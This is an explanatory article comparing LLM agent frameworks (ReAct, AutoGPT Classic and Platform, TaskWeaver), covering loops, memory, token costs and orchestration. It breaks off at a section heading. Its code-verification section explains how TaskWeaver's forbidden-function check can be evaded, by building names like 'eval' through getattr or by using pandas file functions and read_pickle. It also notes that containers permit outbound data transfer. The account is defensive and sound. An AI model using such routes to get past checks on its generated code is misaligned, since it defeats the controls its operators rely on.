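# Multi-agent LLM frameworks compared: AutoGPT, TaskWeaver and static versus dynamic orchestration

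## What does an agent framework do that a chatbot does not?

An agent framework is software that lets a large language model work through a task in many steps. On its own, a language model takes in and produces text. A person who asks a chatbot to fix a program gets a suggestion, then has to run the code, paste the error message into the chat and ask again. An agent framework automates these steps. It sends the task to the model, carries out the action named in the model's reply, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit. Developers call a model that works in such a loop an agent.

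Interest in these programs took off in the spring of 2023 with AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop of this kind. Researchers then released AutoGen, MetaGPT and other systems in which several agents share a task. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, built for data analysis, followed in November.

### Text in, text out

Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, write a model as a function, y = LM(c), that takes a context c and returns an output y. The function keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot can refer to an earlier remark because the program around the model has put the conversation so far back into c. So even a plain chat window has some software around the model, and a framework has much more.

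Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. Vendors charge by the token, usually at a higher rate for output than for input. In spring 2023, GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens.

Those prices matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent that keeps its whole history resends it at every step. If the instructions and the task take up p tokens and each step adds k more, call number n reads p + (n − 1)k tokens, and n calls together read np + kn(n − 1)/2. With p = 1,000 and k = 500, a run of 20 steps reads 115,000 tokens, although the history at the end is only 11,000 tokens long. At the 2023 price, the input alone costs $3.45. A run of 40 steps costs $12.90, nearly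 four times as much for twice the steps. The 20-step run would also have exceeded the context window of the cheapest version of GPT-4, which was about 8,000 tokens, since its last call needs 10,500 tokens of input.

Real runs show the same imbalance between reading and writing. Pan and colleagues measured a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair. Per task, it made about 23 model calls, read about 283,600 tokens and wrote 3,500, a ratio of about 80 to 1. Early users learned this from their bills. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, said in Kahn's (2023) Fortune article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that accidental charges were the most immediate risk of the new programs.

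### Tool calls and the ReAct loop

A model cannot open a file or search the web itself, but it can write a tool call, which names a function and its arguments, for instance a search function and the name to look up. The surrounding program reads the call, runs the function and returns the result as text. At first, developers had to describe the expected format in the prompt, with no guarantee that the model would follow it. OpenAI built structured tool calls into its programming interface in June 2023, three months after AutoGPT appeared. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the protocol generalised the idea so that tools no longer depended on one vendor's interface.

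The usual pattern for putting tool calls in a loop comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a name that joins "reasoning" and "acting". At step t the model sees a context made up of everything so far:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Here each o is an observation, meaning text returned from outside, and each a is an action. The model produces the next action from c_t. Yao and colleagues expanded the set of permitted actions from A, the things an agent can do in its environment, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An "action" in L is a thought. It doesn't affect the environment or return an observation, and is only added to the context for the next step. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the actions in A were searching for a page, looking up a string on it, and finishing with an answer.

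A framework's core loop, with the thoughts folded into the model's reply, looks roughly like this:

```
context = instructions + tool_descriptions + task
repeat at most max_steps times:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply is a final answer:
        return reply
    result = run(reply.tool, reply.arguments)
    context = context + reply + result
return "step limit reached"
```

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) distinguishes an agent, which works in a repeating loop, from a text generator, which answers once and stops. By that test, some chatbots are already agents. ChatGPT with Code Interpreter was executing the code it wrote in 2023. The useful contrast is therefore between two ways of running a model, and one product can offer both.

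The loop's original results were more mixed than its popularity suggests. Yao and colleagues tested it on PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and compared it with versions that used only thoughts or only actions. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the full loop scored 27.4%, compared with 29.4% for thoughts alone and 25.7% for actions alone. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, the full loop scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for thoughts alone and 58.9% for actions alone. Adding thoughts to actions thus gained about two points on each test, while adding Wikipedia access to thoughts helped only on FEVER. The gains were much larger in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where ReAct beat earlier trained agents by 34 points.

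Yao and colleagues checked 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, half of them failures. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only method's failures and none of ReAct's. However, ReAct sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Nearly half of its failures were reasoning errors, a category that included these repetitions.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later challenged the explanation for ReAct's good results. In its ALFWorld experiments, the gain came mostly from worked examples that closely resembled the task, rather than from interleaving thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, were enough to hurt performance. This is a serious objection to the reasoning half of ReAct, at least for the models of that time. It doesn't apply to the acting half, because an agent that has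 to find out what is in a file still needs to act, read the result and act again. Later frameworks kept that cycle, and TaskWeaver's designers name ReAct as their pattern.

### The jobs around the model

Nearly every line of the pseudocode leaves a choice to the framework's developer. In the first line, prompt assembly, the developer chooses which instructions, tool descriptions, examples and pieces of history go into the context, and how to word them. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), small changes in a tool's description can change what the model manages to do with it.

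Adding each result to the context will eventually overflow the window, so a framework needs a way to manage memory. It has to drop, summarise or select from the history, and it can also store material in files or a database and fetch it when a later step needs it. Derouiche, Brahmi and Mazeni (2025), in *Agentic AI Frameworks*, distinguish short-term memory, which holds the current conversation or task, from long-term memory, which lasts across sessions. De Macedo sets a stricter standard for managing the context, which requires choosing text according to what the current step needs rather than cutting it by length alone.

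Tool execution means reading the model's call, running it and returning the output. Someone has to decide whether the code runs on the user's machine or in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Someone also has to decide which actions run automatically, which need a person's approval and which the program refuses.

The framework also handles orchestration, which means choosing which agent or step runs next and with what input. The pseudocode needs almost none, since the same model always goes next. The job grows quickly when separate model calls write a plan, write code and check the result.

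An agent framework also needs a way to stop, because a model may declare a task finished too early or never. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework with two ways to do this. The prompt of its standard assistant tells the model to write "TERMINATE" when everything is done, and a developer can also set a maximum number of automatic replies in Python code. The model may not follow the instruction in its prompt, but the limit in the code applies whatever the model writes. The same difference between prompts and code affects all of an agent framework's other jobs.

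Error handling covers tools that fail, malformed calls and code that crashes. The simplest method is to give the model the error message as another observation and let it try again, up to a set number of times. TaskWeaver, for instance, lets the model rewrite failing code up to three times (Qiao, Li and colleagues, *TaskWeaver*, 2023).

Other writers divide the work differently. De Macedo lists four essentials (loop, tools, context management and control), while Pan and colleagues list eleven, including budget control and a replayable record of each run. Much of the recent literature calls this layer a harness. De Macedo reserves "framework" for software that combines several agents, and "harness" for the layer that makes a single agent act reliably. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to the systems of 2023, many of which did some of both.

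These choices can change results substantially even when the model stays the same. Pan and colleagues ran a controller program for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with the model gpt-5.4-mini, and it solved 36% of the tasks. The same model solved 57.3% when it ran in OpenAI's Codex command-line agent with a short written description of the controller's policy as ordinary instructions. The 21-point gap cannot be attributed to any one job in the list, because the two set-ups differed in several parts and an automated search had produced the controller for a different model, Claude Opus 4.6.

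### From AutoGPT to Microsoft Agent Framework

The first two popular frameworks appeared within days of each other. Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a venture capital firm, shared an autonomous agent on Twitter on 28 March 2023, then published a pared-down, 140-line version called BabyAGI. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company with roots in video games, uploaded AutoGPT on 30 March. Kahn notes that Nakajima's original agent only wrote out its responses, and that other developers added the ability to act on them.

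Multi-agent frameworks appeared in the same year. CAMEL assigned roles to agents that talked to each other. MetaGPT imitated a software company, with agents in roles such as project manager and developer. AutoGen, from Microsoft Research and three universities, followed in August. TaskWeaver, also from Microsoft, came out in November. LangGraph, which arranges the work as a graph of steps, and CrewAI, which builds teams of agents with assigned roles, arrived around the start of 2024.

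On 1 October 2025 Microsoft (2025) introduced Microsoft Agent Framework, which merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's kit for connecting models to business software. VentureBeat reported that the two older products went into maintenance mode, in which they get bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features. Version 1.0 of the new framework came out on 3 April 2026. AutoGPT is now very different, and its site offers a visual canvas on which users build agents from blocks.

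All of these systems are commonly called "multi-agent", but the term covers different designs. Petrova and colleagues describe the agents in the research field of that name, which goes back to the 1980s, as autonomous entities that negotiate and coordinate in pursuit of individual as well as shared goals. In a language-model framework, two "agents" may be the same backbone model called with two different prompts. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* presents AutoGPT as a multi-agent framework, yet it began as a single agent in a loop. TaskWeaver has a planner and a code interpreter inside one system, and Qiao and colleagues treat a multi-agent version as an expansion of their design. AutoGen is a toolkit for building a pair of agents, a group chat or some other arrangement. A claim that "multi-agent frameworks" do better or worse than single agents can therefore mean different things, depending on which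 kind of system it refers to.

The frameworks differ in scheduling, extension and planning, and these differences are more informative than the number of agents. Scheduling covers which agent passes work to which, and whether any steps can run at the same time. Extension is what a user has to write to give the system a new ability, which may be a single Python function, a new role or a whole new agent. For planning, either a developer sets the steps before the run (a static workflow) or a model chooses them as it goes (dynamic orchestration). Microsoft Agent Framework supports both, and Microsoft recommends dynamic orchestration for open-ended tasks and static workflows for repeatable business processes.

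## How does AutoGPT carry out a task?

AutoGPT now refers to two programs that work differently. In the original, released in March 2023 and now called AutoGPT Classic, a language model chooses every step during the run. In the current AutoGPT Platform, the user sets out the steps in advance by connecting blocks on a canvas, and a model chooses the next step only where the user has added a block for that purpose.

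### Goals and prompt

A run of Classic began with a name for the agent, a one-sentence role and up to five goals. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example of an agent named Story-GPT, whose role is to write stories and whose only goal is a story about flowers. As Grootendorst explains in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, users could also give the program a short request, such as a recipe for vegan chocolate, and have GPT-4 write the name, the description and five goals. The program saved these settings and offered to reuse them at the next start.

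AutoGPT put the settings at the top of the system prompt, the standing instructions that open every call to the model. Below them it added a long text that was nearly the same for every user. In the 2023 source code, this text warned the model that its short-term memory held about 4,000 words, so it should save important information to files at once. It also told the model to work without the user's help, criticise its own behaviour and finish in as few steps as possible, because every command had a cost.

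AutoGPT called its tools "commands". The prompt listed 20 of them in every run, including a Google search, reading a web page, reading and writing files, running a Python file, generating an image and posting a tweet. Users could switch on four more, for shell commands, downloads and audio transcription. Four of the 20 started, messaged, listed and deleted sub-agents, which ran on GPT-3.5 and took over simple jobs. These sub-agents were the closest the original AutoGPT came to a multi-agent system. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, a post on the Jina AI company blog, found them intriguing but immature, and suggested letting them work at the same time and talk to one another.

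### One cycle

Each cycle started with a call to the model. According to the code in AutoGPT's *chat.py*, the program put the messages in a fixed order:

1. the system prompt
2. the current date and time
3. up to ten records from memory, under a line that presented them as events from the model's past
4. as much of the recent history as would fit
5. a short request to choose the next command in the required format

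According to a note in AutoGPT's source code, the closing request is there because the material in the middle of the prompt could distract the model and make it forget that its job was to find the next task. The developers had seen this problem early and tried to fix it by adding one more line to the prompt.

The model had to reply in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read. Here is an invented reply in AutoGPT's format, from an agent with the goal of comparing electric kettles:

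```json
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need current prices before I can compare the kettles.",
    "reasoning": "The first goal depends on prices and I have none yet.",
    "plan": "- search for prices\n- save them to a file\n- write the comparison",
    "criticism": "I should not open more pages than I need.",
    "speak": "I will look up kettle prices first."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
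    "args": {"input": "electric kettle prices"}
  }
}
```

The "thoughts" field served the same purpose as the thoughts in ReAct, with a plan and some self-criticism added. The program printed this text for the user and kept it in the history, but acted only on the "command" field. Because a model could return broken JSON, the program tried several ways to repair the reply before reading the command.

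Next the program displayed the command with its arguments and waited for the user. Typing "y" ran the command, "y -5" approved five commands in a row, and "n" ended the program. The program treated any other text as feedback, so it skipped the command and gave the model the user's words instead of a result. Users could also start the program in continuous mode, in which it never waited for approval and stopped after a set number of cycles only if the user had chosen a limit. AutoGPT's *Introduction* to Classic says that the user has to authorise every action, which is true of the default mode but not of continuous mode.

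After running a command, the program put the output in a message, such as "Command google returned:" followed by the search results. It added this message to the history, saved a record of the step in memory and began the next cycle. It handled errors the same way, so the model could read them and try something else.

The model ended a run by choosing the command task_complete, which the prompt listed twice, apparently by mistake. The program didn't check whether the agent had reached its goals, and it didn't keep a to-do list or mark steps as done. The plan was a text field that the model rewrote in every reply.

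### What the program remembered

The program kept the full history of a run but sent the model only the newest part. For older material it relied on a separate memory. After each step it combined the model's reply, the result and the user's response into one text. It sent this text to an OpenAI model that returned an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. By default AutoGPT stored the texts and their embeddings in a JSON file on the user's computer.

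To retrieve records, the program took the last nine messages of the history as one text, q, and computed its embedding e(q). It then scored every stored record m_i by the dot product

s_i = e(m_i) · e(q)

which is large when the two texts are alike. The ten records with the highest scores went into the prompt. If the system prompt, the date and these records together came to more than 2,500 tokens, the program removed records, starting with the lowest score, until they fitted.

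This "long-term memory" was weaker than its name suggests. Each step added three messages to the history (the closing request, the model's reply and the result), so the nine messages used to search for similar records covered the last three steps. The best matches would usually be the records of those same steps, which were already in the prompt as recent history. In this version of the code, the program also emptied the default memory file at start-up, so nothing in it survived a restart.

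Users could replace the file with a vector database, which is built for searching embeddings. Xiao thought this excessive, because comparing a query with 10,000 stored records one by one takes less than a second, while a GPT-4 call took about ten seconds. The developers later dropped the databases because work on the memory system had made them incompatible, according to AutoGPT's *v0.4.0 Release* notes. AutoGPT's *Memory* page lists the JSON file as the usual default after that. The version Grootendorst describes also used the stored records differently, by having a model summarise all earlier actions and putting the summary in the prompt. On the first cycle, the summary contained only the words "I was created".

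### Cost, loops and lost goals

Xiao estimated in April 2023 what a run would cost if every GPT-4 call filled an 8,000-token window, with 80% of the tokens as input. Each step would cost 6.4 × $0.03 + 1.6 × $0.06 = $0.288. Xiao considered 50 steps common for a small task, which would bring the total to $14.40.

The figure is slightly lower under the program's own rules. It reserved 1,000 tokens for the reply, so with an 8,000-token window it could send at most 7,000. If the system prompt and memories take 2,500 tokens and each step adds 900 to the history (300 from the reply and 600 from the result), the input rises from 2,500 tokens on the first call to 6,100 on the fifth, for a total of 21,500. Each of the other 45 calls sends the full 7,000. The run uses 336,500 input tokens, which cost $10.10, and 15,000 output tokens, which cost $0.90. The total is $11, more than nine tenths of it for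 input.

These sums apply to users who ran the main loop on GPT-4. The code called the model listed as "fast" in the settings, which was the cheaper GPT-3.5 by default.

On the same assumptions, sending the whole history would have cost far more, about $38 for 50 calls that read about 1.23 million tokens. The last call would have needed 46,600 tokens, nearly six times the window. The cut-off saved money, but it made the agent forget earlier steps. After the prompt and memories take up 2,500 tokens, there is room for 4,500 tokens of history, which is the last five steps. If a search fails at step 12, the context at step 30 may not include it. With the same goals, similar recent messages and no record of the failure, the model is likely to propose the same search again. Xiao pointed to tweets from users whose agents were still stuck in loops after a whole night.

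The lost goals need a different explanation, because the program included the goals in the first message of every call. In notes from September 2023, AutoGPT's developers wrote that an agent may still change or widen its task. They also wrote that it often fails to notice when an action didn't have the intended result and carries on as if it had, and that unnecessary text in the prompt can worsen its performance. They added that a memory system uses extra tokens and may help only in long runs.

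Xiao blamed the loops mainly on GPT-4's weakness at breaking a task into parts and on a list of commands that was too short. If that is right, better memory alone would not have stopped them. A stronger model in the same control loop should do much better, and tests from the time bear this out.

### Tests on shopping and household tasks

In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (June 2023), Yang, Yue and He compared several backbone models in AutoGPT's loop. They gave the program each task as its goal and turned every action the test environment allowed into a tool. Tool descriptions alone gave poor results, so they added one to three usage examples. This fits with the later criticism that ReAct's success on ALFWorld rested largely on well-chosen examples.

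One test was WebShop, a copy of an online shop with about 1.18 million products taken from Amazon. An instruction might ask for a folding storage box of a certain size and material below a certain price. A run succeeded only if the agent bought a product that matched the instruction in item, attributes, options and price. Yang and colleagues used only the first 50 instructions to save money. The other test was ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, with 134 games that the trained baseline hadn't seen. In both tests the baseline was an imitation model, which is smaller and trained to copy demonstrations of the task.

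| System | WebShop success (50 tasks) | ALFWorld success (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 0.227 | 0.306 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 0.240 | 0.485 |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 0.140 | 0.082 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 0.120 | 0.075 |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 plus one suggestion | 0.300 | 0.515 |
| GPT-4 plus five suggestions | 0.320 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 plus one suggestion | 0.200 | 0.030 |
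| GPT-3.5 plus five suggestions | 0.230 | not tested |

Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT with GPT-4 outperformed the trained models. It clearly did on ALFWorld, where it won 65 games and the imitation model won 41, although AutoGPT had only 35 steps per game and the imitation model had 50. The evidence is much weaker on WebShop. AutoGPT's score of 0.24 equals 12 tasks out of 50, and the imitation model's score works out at between 11 and 12, so the two were level, although AutoGPT had 20 steps and the imitation model had 100. GPT-4 bought something in 68% of its runs, and 35% of those purchases were right, while the imitation model always bought something and was right 23% of the time. The scores for AutoGPT without suggestions come from a single run on each task, because Yang and colleagues saw little variation with the models' randomness setting close to zero.

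The gap between backbone models is far bigger than the choice of baseline could explain. The same loop won 65 ALFWorld games with GPT-4 and 10 with GPT-3.5. Vicuna, an open model, scored nothing because it couldn't produce replies in the required format. These models are long out of date, but the scores show how little the 2023 loop could achieve without a capable model.

The last four rows of the table come from a variant that Yang and colleagues called "additional opinions". Before each step, the program added one or five likely actions from the imitation model to the prompt, with instructions for the language model to treat them as a reference and make its own decision. In one WebShop run, the imitation model's suggested action was to go back to the search page, but GPT-4 did not take that action because it had already found a matching hair towel for $4.99.

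On WebShop the suggestions helped both models. GPT-4 went from 12 successes to 16 on 50 tasks, a small difference even though Yang and colleagues averaged two runs for this variant. They said they didn't know why the suggestions worked. Random suggestions cut GPT-3.5's success rate to 0.06, the same as a rule that always buys the first search result, so the quality of the advice mattered.

GPT-3.5 did worse in ALFWorld, where the imitation model tended to get stuck and in some games repeated one move until the steps ran out. GPT-4 rejected about 85% of its suggestions and won four more games than before. GPT-3.5 often followed the repetitive advice and dropped from ten wins to four. Repetition in the context drew the weaker model into a loop but did little harm to the stronger one, which supports Xiao's view that the model was a large part of the problem.

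### The AutoGPT Platform

Xiao also complained that the original AutoGPT could not save a successful series of steps for reuse, a problem that a better model would not have fixed. A user who had paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe had to pay it again for a Thanksgiving recipe. On the Platform, the user builds the series of steps first, saves it and can then run it with new inputs as often as needed.

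Development has moved to this product. Classic is still available, but its *Introduction* has a notice that the project no longer supports it from a security perspective and will not update its dependencies or fix issues. The lack of support is serious because Classic reads web pages and, if the user allows it, runs shell commands.

According to AutoGPT's *Agent Builder Guide*, each block on the Platform performs a single action, such as generating text or calling an outside service. Input blocks define what the agent needs from its user, and output blocks define what it returns. A trigger block starts the agent automatically when something happens elsewhere. Every block has input and output pins, each with a type such as text, number or file. The user draws lines from outputs to inputs, and only compatible types will connect.

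Nobody writes down the order of the steps, because it follows from the connections. The rules are in AutoGPT's *Data Flow & Execution*:

- A run begins at every starting node, meaning an agent input block or any executable block with no incoming connection.
- A block runs once all its connected inputs have received data and all its required inputs have a value. The user can also type a value directly into a pin.
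- Blocks that don't depend on each other can run in any order. The documentation lists this under "parallel execution", though the rule itself doesn't promise that they run at the same moment.
- The run ends when no further block can start. Conditional branches mean that some blocks may never run.

An agent might receive a company's name, look up its share price, search for news about it and write a short note. The price block and the news block need only the name, so both are ready as soon as the user enters it. The writing block has two connected inputs and waits for both. If the news search returns a list, the user can have the next block handle each item separately.

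If the price lookup fails, the agent keeps running and the price block sends the error out through its error pin. The user can connect that pin to an output block, which reports the problem in the result, or to another block that supplies a fallback, such as a different price service. If the pin is unconnected, the writing block never receives its second input and doesn't run, so the agent can finish without a note or an explanation in its output. In Classic, the model would have read the error message and picked another command, but on the Platform the user has to plan for the failure when drawing the graph.

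### Blocks that let a model choose

For most of the Platform's AI blocks, the connections the user has drawn determine what runs next. AutoGPT's *Large Language Model (LLM) Blocks* describes blocks that generate text, fill in a structured form, continue a conversation, write a list or summarise a document. Each sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. Even the summariser, which may call the model many times, follows a fixed rule. It splits the text, summarises the pieces, combines the summaries and repeats if the result is still too long. A conditional branch can make the route depend on a model's answer, but only among routes the user has already drawn.

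The exception is the Smart Decision Maker block, which AutoGPT introduced in version 0.5.0 of the Platform's beta. Its model chooses which tools to call from a set of other blocks in the same graph. In its original mode, the block calls the model once and passes the chosen tool calls to the Platform to carry out.

In December 2025 the developer majdyz (2025) proposed an "agent mode" for this block, in which it runs the chosen tools itself, returns the results to the model and calls it again until the model requests no more tools. One setting controls this behaviour. The default, 0, keeps the single call, a positive number limits the rounds, and −1 lets the block continue until the model is finished. The mode shipped in January 2026, according to the release notes of AutoGPT (2026). The April notes from AutoGPT (2026) list an extended-thinking mode for an "OrchestratorBlock", and this is probably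 the same block renamed or its successor.

Agent mode brings back Classic's loop as one block within a graph, along with some of Classic's problems. An automated review of majdyz's code pointed out that the block adds the model's reasoning, its replies and all tool outputs to the prompt in every round. The review recommended checking that something limits this growth, especially when the user hasn't limited the number of rounds.

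## How does TaskWeaver carry out a task?

TaskWeaver answers a request by running short Python programs that a language model writes. A program can call several tools, repeat an operation for every item in a list and keep the results in memory for the next program. The original AutoGPT instead chose one ready-made command per cycle and copied its output into the next prompt. TaskWeaver's designers call their approach "code-first" and built it for data analysis, where a single table can be too big for a model's context window.

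Qiao and colleagues' main example is a business analyst called Amy, who has a time series of sales figures in an SQL database, which stores data in tables. She wants to find the anomalies, the values that are far from the rest. A general method won't do because she has her own definition of an anomaly and her own algorithm for finding them. In a January 2024 post, Qiao and colleagues followed her request through the system.

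### The Planner and the Code Interpreter

The Planner receives Amy's request, breaks it into sub-tasks and writes the final answer. The Code Generator writes Python for one sub-task at a time. The Planner and the Code Generator are both calls to a language model, each with its own prompt. The Code Executor is ordinary software that runs the code and keeps its variables. TaskWeaver groups the Code Generator and the Code Executor as the Code Interpreter, which the Planner instructs as if it were one agent.

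TaskWeaver calls the Planner and the Code Interpreter "roles", and users can add more, such as one that searches the web. Microsoft explains that roles can exchange messages only with the Planner, which keeps the Planner in control of the conversation. Each role has a reply function that takes the conversation so far and returns one message for the Planner. If a web-search role finds an exchange rate that the Code Interpreter needs, the Planner has to repeat the rate in its next instruction. This requires an extra model call, and the Planner could copy the number wrongly. In September 2024 the developers added a shared memory for information that several roles need, according to the copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms.

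### Amy's request from start to finish

The Planner's first prompt contains Amy's request, a description of the Code Interpreter and, if the user has supplied any, examples of good plans. The Planner decides to pull the data from the database first and describe its schema (the column names and types).

It passes this step to the Code Generator, whose prompt describes its job and lists the available plugins. A plugin is a Python function that comes with a written description of its arguments and return values. One of them, sql_pull_data, takes a request in ordinary language and returns a data frame, which is a table that the Python library pandas holds in memory. The code for this step might look like this:

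```python
df, description = sql_pull_data("pull the sales time series")
df.dtypes
```

The Code Executor runs the code, and the output shows two columns, date and value. The Planner can now settle the next step. Amy's algorithm is in a second plugin, anomaly_detection, whose arguments include the name of the time column and the name of the value column. The Planner may ask Amy to confirm that date and value are the right ones, or it may go ahead without asking. The Code Generator then writes something like:

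```python
result, summary = anomaly_detection(
    df, time_col_name="date", value_col_name="value")
```

The sample version of this plugin in TaskWeaver's repository computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the value column and marks every value x for which |x − μ| > 3σ. A user like Amy would replace this rule with her own. She also wants a chart, and since no plugin draws one, the Code Generator writes the plotting code from scratch. The Planner then turns the results into a reply.

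Like ReAct, the Planner reads each result before it decides on the next action. An agent that wrote all the code at the start would have had to guess the column names, and a wrong guess such as "timestamp" would have crashed the second plugin.

TaskWeaver can handle the same request differently from one run to the next. In the README's example, a price forecast for QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, the Planner may stop to ask which prediction algorithm to use, although it did not in the demonstration video.

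### Planning in two phases

The Planner writes its plan twice. In the first phase it splits the request into small sub-tasks and notes how each one depends on the others. In the second it merges sub-tasks that the Code Interpreter can carry out together. There are three possible relations between a sub-task and an earlier one:

- Sequential dependency: the sub-task needs the earlier result, but one program can do both, because the model doesn't have to see the result in between.
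- Interactive dependency: the sub-task needs the earlier result, and the model or the user has to see that result before the work can continue.
- No dependency: the sub-task doesn't need the earlier result.

Suppose a user asks how many complete rows there are in a file called a.csv. The first plan could be:

1. Load a.csv.
2. Remove the rows with missing values (sequentially depends on 1).
3. Count the remaining rows (sequentially depends on 2).
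4. Report the count to the user (interactively depends on 3).

The Code Generator can write the first three steps as one program, because the code for removing and counting rows is the same whatever the file contains. The final plan has two steps:

1. Load a.csv, remove the rows with missing values and count the rest.
2. Report the count to the user.

Suppose the request is to read a file called manual.txt and follow the instructions in it. The initial plan has two steps, reading the file and following the instructions. The second step depends interactively on the first, because the model can't write code for instructions it hasn't read. The steps can't be merged, so the final plan is the same as the initial one.

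Merging steps saves model calls. Each step that needs code takes one Planner call and one Code Generator call, and the Planner needs one more call to write the answer. A plan with m such steps therefore takes 2m + 1 calls if all the code works the first time. The plan for a.csv would take seven calls without merging and three with it. Amy's request takes at least five because the detection step has to wait for the column names. The sql_pull_data plugin also calls a model to turn her words into a database query.

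Merging steps means the Planner sees fewer intermediate results. If almost every row of a.csv has a missing value, the merged program will return a correct but tiny count, and the output won't show why unless the code also prints how many rows it removed. The LLM also assigns the dependency labels, and it can get them wrong. If it wrongly labels Amy's detection step as sequential, the Code Generator has to write code without seeing the column names. A wrong name may crash the program or, worse, match another numeric column and produce a wrong answer without any error.

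The TaskWeaver documentation gives an example in which the Planner handles a simple request to generate ten random numbers. The Planner writes a first plan, a final plan, the current step and a message to the Code Interpreter. Microsoft says the agent may lose track of the task without this breakdown and a record of the current step. AutoGPT kept no such record. The Planner can still change its plan after any result, so its orchestration is dynamic.

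### Data that stays in memory

Many agent frameworks put intermediate results in the prompt as text, or save them to a file and read them back. Qiao and colleagues considered both methods error-prone and warned that the data could exceed the prompt's token limit.

In TaskWeaver, the code keeps a table in a variable, such as df, and passes that variable to the next plugin. The model reads only what the code prints, such as the column names or a count. If the model had to read a table of 10,000 rows as text, and each row held a date and a number and took about 15 tokens, the table would take 150,000 tokens. That is about 18 times the 8,192-token context window of the original GPT-4. Even with a large enough window, reading the table once would have cost $4.50 at the original GPT-4's price. Writing it out again for another tool would have cost $9, and the model could have changed a digit.

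Files also keep the data out of the prompt, but a format such as CSV doesn't record the type of each column, so dates can be read back as plain text. A data frame keeps its column types when it passes from one plugin to another.

A model call that writes code can also do more than one that issues a single command. If Amy wanted the same analysis for 50 shops, AutoGPT Classic would need at least 50 cycles. TaskWeaver's model can write one program that calls the plugin 50 times in a loop, and can also have it skip shops with too little data or sort the results.

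Variables remain available from one program to the next because TaskWeaver keeps one Python process running for the whole session. Microsoft's *Code Execution* page explains that this process is a Jupyter kernel, the software that runs code in Jupyter notebooks. In a notebook, people write code in cells, and each cell can use variables created by earlier ones. TaskWeaver works the same way, except that the user writes requests and the model writes the cells. If Amy next asks to see only the anomalies in December, the new code can filter the existing result without querying the database again.

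The model needs to know which variables exist, and their names appear in the earlier code. In January 2026 a developer was working on a branch of the source code named "add_variables_to_code_generator", according to a development guide from TaskWeaver (2026). The name suggests that the developers wanted to give the Code Generator information about the variables directly.

### Checks on generated code

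A program that can do almost anything with Amy's data can also damage it. Microsoft's *Code Verification* page gives the example of a program that reads a file called abc.py and passes its contents to Python's exec function, which runs text as code. Reading the program isn't enough to tell what it will do, because that depends on what is in the file.

TaskWeaver can restrict code in two ways before running it. The Code Generator's prompt can include instructions, such as not to import the os module, which gives access to the operating system. TaskWeaver can also parse the code into an abstract syntax tree, a structured description of its parts, and check every import and function call. The line exec(code) appears in the tree as a call to exec with the argument code, so the check can distinguish it from the word "exec" in a comment, which a simple text search would flag.

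By default, the rules allow imports from only eight modules, including pandas, numpy and matplotlib. They also block nine functions, including exec, eval and open. If the code breaks a rule, TaskWeaver sends the errors to the Code Generator, which can rewrite the code up to three times. The same limit applies to code that passes the check but crashes. A single failing step can therefore take up to four Code Generator calls before the problem goes back to the Planner, which can change the plan or tell the user.

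A list of forbidden names is easy to get around in Python, because code can assemble a function's name while running and look it up, for example with getattr. A check that searches for calls to eval would miss code that joins "ev" and "al" and passes the result to getattr. In January 2026, the developer liqul (2026) closed several such routes in *Fix security concerns* by adding getattr and similar functions to the blocked list and making the check flag calls it doesn't recognise. The allowed modules leave other gaps. Code can still read and write files when open is blocked, because pandas has its own functions for both. One of them, read_pickle, can run code hidden in the file it loads.

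The check was also off by default. The change by liqul was meant to turn it on automatically in "local" mode, where generated code runs directly on the user's machine. A later proposal in the TaskWeaver repository to turn it on in every mode was still open when the project closed.

The open proposal would also have fixed an apparent bug in the January change. The automatic switch added the rules to the Code Generator's prompt, but the syntax-tree check still used the user's original setting, which was off by default. Users in local mode would have seen a message that verification was on when only the prompt instructions were in force.

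### Running code in a container

Since 27 March 2024, TaskWeaver has by default run the generated code in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own file system. In local mode, the code runs as a subprocess of TaskWeaver on the user's computer, so a malicious user or a mistake by the model can do damage there. Microsoft warns against using local mode when people the developer doesn't trust have access to the agent.

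The container can access only the current session's folder on the user's machine, so a user who wants to analyse a file has to upload it first. The container also takes longer to start, and it includes only the packages that the developer has installed in it.

By default, code in the container can connect to outside servers, so harmful code could send the uploaded data elsewhere. The container therefore protects the rest of the computer better than it protects that data. Microsoft gives separate instructions for blocking internet access, but this also stops any plugin that needs an online service from working.

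### Plugin-only mode and saved experience

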